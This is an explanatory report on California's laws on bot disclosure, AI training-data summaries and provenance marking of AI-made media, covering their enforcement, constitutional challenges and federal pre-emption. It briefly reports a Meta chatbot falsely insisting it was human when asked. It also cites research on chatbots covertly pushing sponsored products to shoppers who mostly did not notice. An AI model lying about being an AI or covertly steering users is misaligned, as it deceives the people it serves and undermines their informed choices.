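# California's AI transparency laws: bot disclosure, training data and the marking of AI-made media

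## What the laws cover, who enforces them and what limits them

California has passed a number of laws on AI disclosure, including rules for police reports and campaign materials. Three of them cover bots that pose as people, AI training data, and the marking of AI-made images, video and audio. Senate Bill (SB) 1001, from 2018, covers bots, meaning online accounts whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, automated. It prohibits passing a bot off as human to push a sale or sway a vote, but a person who clearly discloses that the account is a bot does not break the law. Assembly Bill (AB) 2013, from 2024, requires developers of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video, to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act (the Transparency Act), also from 2024, applies to "covered providers", meaning those who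 create generative AI systems that the public in California can use. They must put a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that viewers cannot see, in the images, video and audio their systems make. They must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether a file came from their system.

The laws' disclosures are meant for different audiences. A bot's notice is for the person talking to it, while a training data summary is posted on a web page for the public. People can't see a latent disclosure, so software has to read it. That is one reason the Transparency Act now applies to more than AI companies. Later amendments added large online platforms (social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users), which will have to look for provenance data, the information about where a piece of content came from and how it has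 changed.

Crowell & Moring's *California's AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May Be Amended to Regulate Social Media* (2025) gives SB 942's original start date as January 1, 2026. AB 853 moved the start to August 2, 2026, to match the European Union's timetable for its own transparency rules, according to the National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026). SB 1000 rewrote the law eight weeks after it took effect, so descriptions from before October 2026 are out of date. The most visible change is that SB 1000 removed the law's limit to systems with more than one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

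| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 28, 2018 | SB 1001 | Governor Jerry Brown signs the bot disclosure law, operative from July 1, 2019 |
| September 19, 2024 | SB 942 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs the Transparency Act, operative (after a delay) from August 2, 2026 |
| September 28, 2024 | AB 2013 | Newsom signs the training data law, in force from January 1, 2026 |
| October 13, 2025 | AB 853 | Delays SB 942 by seven months; adds duties for platforms, for sites that offer AI systems for download, and for makers of cameras and recorders |
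| September 30, 2026 | SB 1000 | Drops the user threshold and rewrites the covered providers' duties, with immediate effect |
| September 30, 2026 | AB 2713 | Revises what large online platforms must do with provenance data |
| January 1, 2027 | Duties from AB 853, as amended | Large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users; download sites must see that the systems they offer mark their output |
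| January 1, 2028 | Duties from AB 853 | Cameras and recorders produced for sale in California from this date must be able to mark what they capture, and do so by default |

### Who can enforce them

The Transparency Act sets its own penalty for covered providers of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, according to the National Law Review. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can bring the case, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A provider that went thirty days without a working verification tool would owe $150,000 if a court counted one violation a day, which would be a significant sum for a small developer but not for Google.

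SB 1001 and AB 2013 name neither a penalty nor an enforcer. Both depend for enforcement on the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because that law covers "unlawful" practices, a business that breaks almost any other statute breaks it too. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys and county counsels can sue for up to $2,500 per violation. Private people can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. They can win an injunction or get their money back but cannot collect the penalty.

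The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation, since each carries $2,500. If each deceived customer counts as one, whoever used a sales bot that fooled a thousand people could owe $2.5 million. It is unclear how violations would be counted for a missing training data summary. A court could count one per model, one per day or only one in total. Private lawsuits look even more limited under AB 2013. An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings would have to show that the missing summary, rather than the training, caused her a loss.

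Legislators have noticed the gap in SB 1001. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to widen the bot law, *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), reported that the bill's author had agreed to add civil penalties and to name the prosecutors who could seek them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that, among the year's notable AI and privacy bills, only a law on children and companion chatbots gives injured people a new right to sue. The rest leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. The practical effect of all three disclosure laws therefore depends largely on whether a public lawyer decides that a case is worth the time.

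### When the state may compel speech

A company that does end up in court has a strong argument under the First Amendment, which protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. Every disclosure law involves compelled speech, meaning speech the government requires. How vulnerable a law is to this argument depends on which of three tests the court applies.

Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate the content of speech. Few laws pass it, because the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which in practice means that no less restrictive law would serve that interest. For commercial speech, roughly advertising and other speech that proposes a deal, courts use an intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial state interest without going much further than necessary.

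The lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but omitted that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to disclose such facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not unduly burden the speaker. The disclosure must also be "purely factual" and "uncontroversial", conditions that the free speech group FIRE stressed in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2024).

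The choice of test can decide the outcome of a case, as it did with AB 587, a 2022 California law on social media. The law required platforms to report to the state on how their terms of service define and address hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, along with statistics on the posts they had flagged. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* quotes the list. X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law during the lawsuit and requires the challenger to show it will probably win. The district court applied *Zauderer* and refused the injunction in December 2023, according to the case history in FindLaw's copy of the appeal ruling.

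The appeals court disagreed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the reporting provisions would probably fail because they were not narrowly tailored. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces the court's central reasoning that whether a company regards certain posts about election fraud as misinformation is an opinion on a sensitive subject, and that writing this opinion into a moderation policy does not make it commercial speech.

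A disclosure law is thus vulnerable when it requires a company to take a position. SB 1001, AB 2013 and the Transparency Act mostly require facts: that an account is automated, which datasets a model was trained on, and which system made a file and when. They therefore fit *Zauderer* much better than AB 587 did. They are weaker on the other half of the test, because *Zauderer* covers commercial speakers. A bot that argues for a candidate isn't selling anything, and neither is someone who uses an image generator for satire. xAI is already challenging AB 2013 on appeal. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

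Opinion is divided on how widely the lenient test should apply. In defending bot disclosure, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a 2018 decision in which another appeals court said that judges routinely uphold disclosure rules because they burden speech less than the alternatives. But Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the Supreme Court "should reconsider *Zauderer*", a remark that AEI, a conservative think tank, cited in its comment on the X Corp. ruling. If a majority of the Court ever agreed with him, all three laws would be harder to defend.

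### How a file can carry its origin

The Transparency Act also has a practical limit. Its marks have to survive ordinary use of pictures and recordings, and the marking techniques fail in different ways.

Metadata is descriptive information stored in the same file as a picture or sound, such as the time a photograph was taken. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for signing it, called C2PA. Software that follows the standard records what made the file and when. It then computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Other software can recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's public certificate. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the checker knows who signed the record and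 that nobody has altered the content since.

A signed record is strong evidence about the signer, but the signer can still lie, and a working camera can photograph a fake on a screen. The record is also very easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the pixels but not the record, and websites often discard metadata when they re-encode uploads to save space. The stripped copy looks normal, so a missing record is not evidence that the media is real or fake.

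An invisible watermark is embedded in the content itself. The generator changes pixels or sound samples by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can identify statistically. Google's SynthID works this way. The watermark can survive a screenshot or moderate compression that would remove metadata, but it holds far less information, often little more than an identifier. Its detector also gives a probability rather than the yes or no that a signature provides. Enough compression, resizing or added noise will make the watermark undetectable.

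In *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called watermarking a technology in its infancy and wrote that common screenshot tools, compression software and image editors strip marks relatively easily. It also described a forgery that takes no skill, in which someone runs a real photograph through a generator that changes nothing except to add a watermark, then posts the result as "proof" that the event never happened. This forgery is possible because a watermark can show that a file passed through an AI system but not that the scene is invented.

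With fingerprinting, the maker computes a compact description of everything its system produces and stores it in a database, leaving the file unchanged. To check a file later, the maker computes its description again and looks for a match. The file contains no fingerprint to strip out, but an exact hash stops matching once the file is re-encoded, so makers need a looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes. A looser fingerprint can match a screenshot, though a heavy crop or a mirrored copy may still defeat it, and the looser the match, the more often it wrongly flags similar files from other sources. A match shows only that the system once produced something nearly identical. Outsiders also have to rely on the maker, which must keep a fingerprint of everything its users generate.

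The methods work better together, because a watermark or a fingerprint can lead back to a signed record that the file has lost. The drafters of AB 2713 seem to have had this in mind. CalMatters' *AB 2713* gives a digest of the bill that predates its signing. In that digest, platforms must detect system provenance data (provenance data that does not identify a user) that is "embedded into, attached to, or associated with" content. That wording could cover a watermark, metadata or a database entry.

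### The federal attempt to displace state laws

Federal law could pre-empt many of these requirements, because a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This has already happened to one Californian law on AI content, AB 2655 of 2024, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. A federal judge struck it down in 2025 under Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

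The Trump administration wants to remove state AI laws much more broadly, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its steps so far. Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order told the Commerce Department to list such laws, including any that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, which is how an opponent of SB 1001, AB 2013 or the Transparency Act would describe that law.

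But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made that point within days. He is a partisan, but he is clearly right about this. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly pre-empt conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the Colorado law, but Colorado replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled.

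Congress could also limit these laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The pre-emption applied to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). AB 2013 would have been more exposed than SB 1001 or the Transparency Act, because choosing training data is a core part of AI development.

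The same pair's FRONTIER Act is more specific. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but not state rules for those who deploy and use AI. That list does not include bots, training data or marks in files, though a court could read "risk transparency" broadly enough to cover them. In November Trahan called for a version that would displace only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. From January 2027, a House with a Democratic majority will decide the bill's fate.

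By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a pre-emption statute, and none of these moves had displaced SB 1001, AB 2013 or the Transparency Act. California had meanwhile extended the Transparency Act to every generative AI system available to the public in the state, regardless of size.

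## The 2019 bot disclosure law and the chatbot rules that followed

According to *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018), SB 1001 was a response to the 2016 presidential election, when bots posted some 3.8 million tweets about the race, or 19 percent of the total. State Senator Robert Hertzberg, who wrote the bill, described undisclosed bots as a new kind of fraud and compared his bill to the laws against phony checks that followed the invention of checking. Like fraud, a violation of SB 1001 is hard to prove.

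### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The prohibition is a single long sentence in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018). To violate it, a person or company must:

1. use a bot to communicate or interact with someone in California online,
2. intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
3. do so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
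4. aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The law's definition of a bot leaves out many of the accounts people complain about, because it covers only accounts where software produces "all or substantially all" of the activity. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, told legislators that humans probably ran most malicious accounts with some automated help, and gave the example of one worker operating 100 accounts as a full-time job. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, published by the trial lawyers' association ABTL, the lawyer Richard Schwartz thought that a customer service account might also escape the law if an employee takes over after a few automated questions. The law also applies only to those who use a bot. The law review comment *I Smell a Bot* points out that someone who only builds one is not liable for what others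 do with it.

On its plain wording, the law covers bots on websites of any size, including a small shop's. The prohibition applies "online", which the statute defines as any public-facing website or app. Some summaries say the bot must also operate on a platform with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and Schwartz and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, read the law that way. But that figure is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the operative rules use only to exempt platforms' service providers from any duty. An earlier draft had defined a bot as an account "on an online platform". On August 24, 2018, the California Legislature deleted those words in the same amendment that added the threshold. The change may have been a drafting slip, and a court might still give weight to what legislators thought they were passing.

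Disclosure is a complete defense under SB 1001 because the law targets the false impression that a human is speaking, and a notice corrects that impression. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. Schwartz thought that the word "bot" in the account's name or biography would probably be enough. The defense doesn't extend to other laws. The law firm Cooley warned that a company with a properly labeled bot could still face a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if its conduct is otherwise deceptive.

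The law does not require platforms to look for bots, label them or remove them. Hertzberg wanted such a requirement and told Eaves that it "would make it meaningful", but the companies were "balking pretty heavily". The law also sets no penalty of its own.

### Three bots

SB 1001 applies most clearly when a bot poses as human and makes false claims to sell something. For example, a supplement company might run an account called Maria, written entirely by software, that joins forums about back pain and falsely claims the company's pills cured her. The case would be much weaker if Maria only quoted an accurate price and linked to the shop, because it is unclear whether posing as human is enough to deceive someone about a message's "content".

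SB 1001 doesn't apply to a bot that spreads a false rumor that a reservoir is poisoned, because no sale or vote is at stake. It also doesn't cover bots that flood a government agency with comments. *I Smell a Bot* describes how bots sent the Federal Communications Commission hundreds of thousands of comments on net neutrality, supporting positions that few people held. California adopted a separate rule on bots in public comment in 2026. How far SB 1001 reaches in elections is unclear. Cooley thought that even indirect influence on a vote might count, and noted that the Russian bots of 2016 posted about race and immigration as well as about candidates.

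The hardest case is a company chatbot that never claims to be human, such as a phone company's help window that answers questions as "Sam" and mentions neither software nor people. Hertzberg said he wasn't targeting bots like this, since people know that a web page's helper is artificial. A company that doesn't intend to mislead doesn't violate SB 1001, even if customers are fooled. But Cooley warned that a service bot that gently suggests an upgrade or a renewal could be promoting a sale, and that a prosecutor might infer intent from the choice to deploy a humanlike bot without a label. Sampson and Van Eecke reported in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the law "has generally been interpreted to include any customer service-related bot". That interpretation seems too broad for a statute with two intent requirements,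 but a notice costs almost nothing, so a cautious company would add one.

### How the bill shrank in 2018

The bill was much broader at first. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) analyzed in April covered any bot used to mislead people, whatever the purpose. It would have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors to let users report suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each one, and send regular reports to the attorney general. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Internet Association and other business groups opposed it.

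In May, EFF (2018) asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill. It argued that bots often carry real people's speech, processed through a program, and that a universal label would restrict poetry bots, political bots and satire. One of its examples was a bot that mocks people who can't resist arguing, even with bots. A label can ruin such a work, because some art depends on the audience not knowing whether a human runs the account.

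EFF also worried that platforms would mistake humans for bots. Platforms guess which accounts are bots from signals such as internet addresses, mouse movement and typing rhythm, so they can misclassify people who use privacy tools or dictate their posts because of a disability. Trolls could file false reports to silence opponents. A person wrongly accused might then have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human.

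EFF accepted that a targeted rule might be justified for bots that push a candidate or ballot measure at large scale, where the harm is a false appearance of public agreement. The final bill came close to that position. Hertzberg limited it to bots used to influence sales or votes, dropped the duties on platforms and changed the definition so that scheduled posts and vacation replies would not make a person's account count as a bot. EFF called the result "a crucial victory".

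Consumers Union opposed the same text for the opposite reason. It wanted legislators to delay the bill and write one aimed at artificial amplification, whether by software or by people with many accounts. The Assembly passed the existing bill anyway by 64 to 14, and the Senate by 32 to 7, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2018).

### No known cases

As of December 2026, more than seven years after SB 1001 took effect, there was no known public enforcement action or reported court decision under it. The state had never planned for many such cases. Schwartz cited an Assembly estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which he took to mean funding for less than one full-time lawyer a year.

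Detecting bots is another obstacle. EFF's Jeremy Gillula said in Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* that governments are badly placed to tell which accounts are bots. He didn't want them to get better at it, because they would need to know where, when and how people made every post. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

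The law may have had some effect despite the lack of cases. Some companies may have labeled their chatbots on their lawyers' advice, which wouldn't show up in court records. But the operators of covert political bots, who have the most to hide, probably had little reason to fear enforcement.

### AB 410 and the attempt to cover every bot

Generative AI made it much easier to build bots that pass for human, and some gave false answers when asked whether they were AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quoted a WIRED test of Max, a Meta chatbot based on the chef Roy Choi. Asked whether it was an AI, Max answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta's interface displayed a notice that the messages were AI-generated. SB 1001 does not require bots to answer truthfully, so the notice might protect Meta even if Max were selling something.

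AB 410, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Lori Wilson, would have closed that gap. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself as a bot in its first message, answered truthfully when asked what it was, and did not attempt to mislead people about being a bot. These rules would have applied whatever the purpose of the conversation. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill would also have removed the exemption for platforms, requiring them to disclose their own bots.

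EFF again objected under the First Amendment, arguing that a disclosure rule for all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant government interest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "debatable" and replied that AI has no speech rights, so a restriction matters only if it burdens a human's expression. A scripted bot repeats what its programmer wrote, but nobody chooses the exact words of a generative model. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 case that technology may weaken the link between a system's output and a human's right to speak. It added that people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine, and that a bot could still discuss any topic after identifying itself.

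This reply is more convincing about the bot's speech than about its operator's. The amended bill put the duty on the person using the bot, who has First Amendment rights and would have to make a statement they might not want to make. The committee partly conceded this, writing that some bots may follow a human's message so closely that the rule would affect that person's rights.

Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, objected that whistleblowers rely on anonymity and may one day use bots to publish what they know, so it preferred the 2018 law's focus on deception for money or votes. It also feared that the draft definition implied that an AI might be a person, because it listed the output of generative AI separately from actions that "are not the result of a person". Wilson rewrote the definition and limited the bill to bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. By July,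 Microsoft supported the bill and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 to 2 on June 3, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee stopped the bill on August 29 by holding it without a recorded vote.

### From intent to the reasonable person

California then wrote narrower rules for particular kinds of chatbots. SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. Unlike SB 1001, SB 243 lets private individuals sue, as the National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) noted.

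AB 1609, which Governor Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, applies a similar test to customer service. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. They must also clearly disclose what it is if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for bills signed in 2026.

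This test makes the case of Sam, the phone company's chatbot, much simpler. The evidence would be the conversation and how an ordinary customer would understand it. A prosecutor would not have to show what the company intended, that Sam deceived anyone about the content of a message, or that a sale was at stake. Over time, fewer chatbots will need a label if people come to assume that every help window is a bot, and more would need one if voices on the phone become more convincing.

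Only public prosecutors can sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, so the total again depends on what a court counts as one violation.

AB 1609 also requires these businesses to make a good faith effort to connect customers with a human within 15 minutes if they ask for one, or to offer an appointment within one business day. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that the bill started with a five-minute limit for large online businesses, and that its disclosure rule once applied to every operator of a customer service chatbot available in the state. Smaller companies now fall under SB 1001 and its intent test instead. Hospitals and consumer reporting agencies are largely exempt from AB 1609.

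### What a label does to the listener

All these rules rest on the assumption that people respond differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. Xueming Luo and co-authors tested this in an early field experiment with more than 6,200 customers, reported in *Marketing Science* in 2019. Chatbots making sales calls sold as well as proficient human workers when customers were not told they were talking to a machine, but telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent.

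Later experiments suggest that a label does much less to weaken an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people policy messages labeled as AI-generated, as human-written or not labeled. The messages moved views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they meant to share it.

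These results don't necessarily conflict. A customer on a sales call can lose interest and hang up, while a survey participant reads the message anyway and may judge it on its merits. Chatbots have also improved greatly since 2019, so Luo's figure is a poor guide to what disclosure would cost a company today.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment with 2,012 people and five leading language models. Participants chose products under five conditions, ranging from ordinary search results with sponsored placement to a chatbot that covertly promoted the sponsored items. Moving the placement from search into a chat had little effect on their choices. Telling the chatbot to persuade had about ten times as much effect, and most shoppers did not notice the persuasion. Labels based on existing e-commerce standards appeared insufficient to make them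 notice it.

People may need to know a bot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on a British sample in July 2026. Participants exchanged two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position, and the researchers varied only the disclosure. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, while another learned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Disclosing that intent reduced persuasion. SB 1001, SB 243 and AB 1609 don't require bots to disclose an intent to persuade, so a sales bot that discloses only that it is a bot meets their disclosure requirements.

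None of these experiments tested the problem that led to SB 1001, which was thousands of accounts posing as a crowd. A label might work better against such accounts, since they persuade people by looking like many humans who agree.

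## The training data disclosure law and xAI's challenge to it

AB 2013, now section 3111 of California's Civil Code, is meant to let Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Privacy groups and the Concept Art Association supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it unless the Legislature amended it.

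The Legislature softened the disclosure requirement from a "description of each dataset" in an earlier version to a "high-level summary of the datasets" in the final law. According to the law firm ECJ, the Legislature recognized with this change that a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. Much of the later dispute is about how much detail the law still requires.

### Who must publish, and what

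The law applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a free or paid generative AI system that Californians can use. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and developers must post their documentation before each new release or substantial modification. As Popular AI points out, the law has no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

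A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. That can include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* noted that the law sets no numerical threshold. A start-up that fine-tunes a free model on court filings and sells it as a legal assistant is therefore probably a developer. It would have to describe the court filings, but probably not the original model's data, because the law requires disclosure of data "used by the developer".

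The summary must cover at least the twelve items in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, which fall into eight groups:

| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose |
| Size and type | The number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers; the types of labels, or the general characteristics of unlabeled data |
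| Copyright and licenses | Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Personal information | Whether the datasets include personal information, or aggregate information about groups of consumers |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why |
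| Dates | The period of collection, whether it is continuing, and when the developer first used the datasets |
| Synthetic data | Whether development of the system used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated |

Developers can answer several of these items with one word that gives the public almost no information. Copyright protects most writing and pictures from the moment someone creates them, so nearly every developer that trains on web pages will have to answer yes to the copyright question. ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines "train" to include testing and validating a system, so the list also covers data used for those purposes.

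The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely for operating aircraft in US airspace, as well as defense or national security systems available only to a federal entity. It has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, lets companies redact them.

AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level" or say how long the summary must be. Crowell wondered whether "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so a developer has to guess how much to write and what could happen if it writes too little.

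### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes all of the company's systems together. It lists their data sources as publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator cannot tell from this summary whether OpenAI trained on her website.

OpenAI is just as broad about the size of the data, which it gives as "trillions of tokens" (the fragments of words that language models process). That could mean two trillion or two hundred trillion, and a reader can't tell how much data each model was trained on. Popular AI reports that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018, but a user can't tell from that whether a particular model was trained on this year's tax rules.

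Other companies' disclosures have been similarly general. xAI's names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave general descriptions without detailing particular datasets. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), Bahrad Sokhansanj, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, considered OpenAI's disclosure the more general of the two.

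The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, answers item by item and follows the law's numbering, which makes a missing answer easy to spot. It discloses that some of the company's datasets use "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that Inflection trained partly on the output of another model. But under purpose, the company wrote that its data furthers its mission to create models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". That is advertising, and it's hard to see how a customer could use it.

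As of December 2026, no known study had scored the summaries against the twelve items. The first summaries may have more influence than their content deserves because, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many developers had been waiting to see what the largest companies would post and would probably copy their approach. ECJ doubts that one collective summary is enough. If a developer lists its sources without matching them to datasets, readers can't tell who supplied or owned each dataset.

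### xAI goes to court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It posted its own limited disclosure the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction.

If the limited disclosure on xAI's page satisfied AB 2013, the company had already complied without giving up a secret and had little to sue about. The state argued that xAI lacked standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring the case, but wouldn't promise not to enforce the law against the company. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that in March, after the judge had asked the state for a further filing, xAI complained that California still hadn't properly said whether it planned to enforce the law. District Judge Jesus Bernal held that the state's refusal made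 the threat of enforcement credible enough for xAI to sue. xAI won only that point in his ruling of March 4, 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

### The trade secret claim

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It gave the example of a developer building a legal model. Everyone knows to collect opinions from the courts' websites, but a developer that also uses a less obvious source may get a better model. Once rivals learn of that source, they can collect the same data.

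xAI made this claim in two forms. The more ambitious one was that AB 2013 takes its property outright, because a trade secret is worth nothing once it is public. If a court agreed, California would have to pay however good its reasons were. The more conventional form asks a court to weigh the company's economic loss, the character of the government's action and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep its secret.

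Julius Hattingh, also of the Institute for Law & AI, knew of no one who had won the outright version of the claim over a trade secret. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), he argued that a developer can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. That argument is weaker for models already on the market, since their developers can no longer decide to stay out of it.

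The timing helps xAI much more with its older models than with its newer ones. xAI says it released Grok-1 in November 2023, two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and Grok-4 in July 2025, ten months after Governor Newsom signed the law. Some of Grok-4's data may be older than the law, but xAI almost certainly expected to have to describe the model.

xAI's best precedent is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law on the disclosure of tobacco ingredients. But that law required the ingredients of each brand, which is much closer to a recipe than a high-level summary is.

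California argues that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bernal reasoned similarly. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, that they differed meaningfully in size from its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. This requirement is awkward for a company that wants to keep those facts secret, though courts can receive such evidence under seal.

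### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI's second claim was that the law forces it to speak and should face strict scrutiny, the test that few laws survive. It also accused California of favoring some viewpoints over others. Its evidence was the exemptions for security, aviation and defense, along with a legislative analysis that mentioned data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". By requiring companies to reveal their data, xAI argued, the state was trying to influence what their models say.

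The state replied that the summaries are commercial speech because they help consumers compare products. Bernal mostly agreed. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, he started from strict scrutiny because AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public. He then asked whether the speech was commercial and found that it probably was. The phrase about biases came from a supporter of the bill, the California Labor Federation, and nothing in the law requires companies to report on bias or change what their models produce. He also found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data.

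But Bernal applied the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which asks whether a law goes further than necessary, rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that he leaned toward seeing the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial but thought the case too different from the misleading advertising at issue in *Zauderer*. He found the record too thin to answer the *Central Hudson* question, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, which isn't enough for an injunction.

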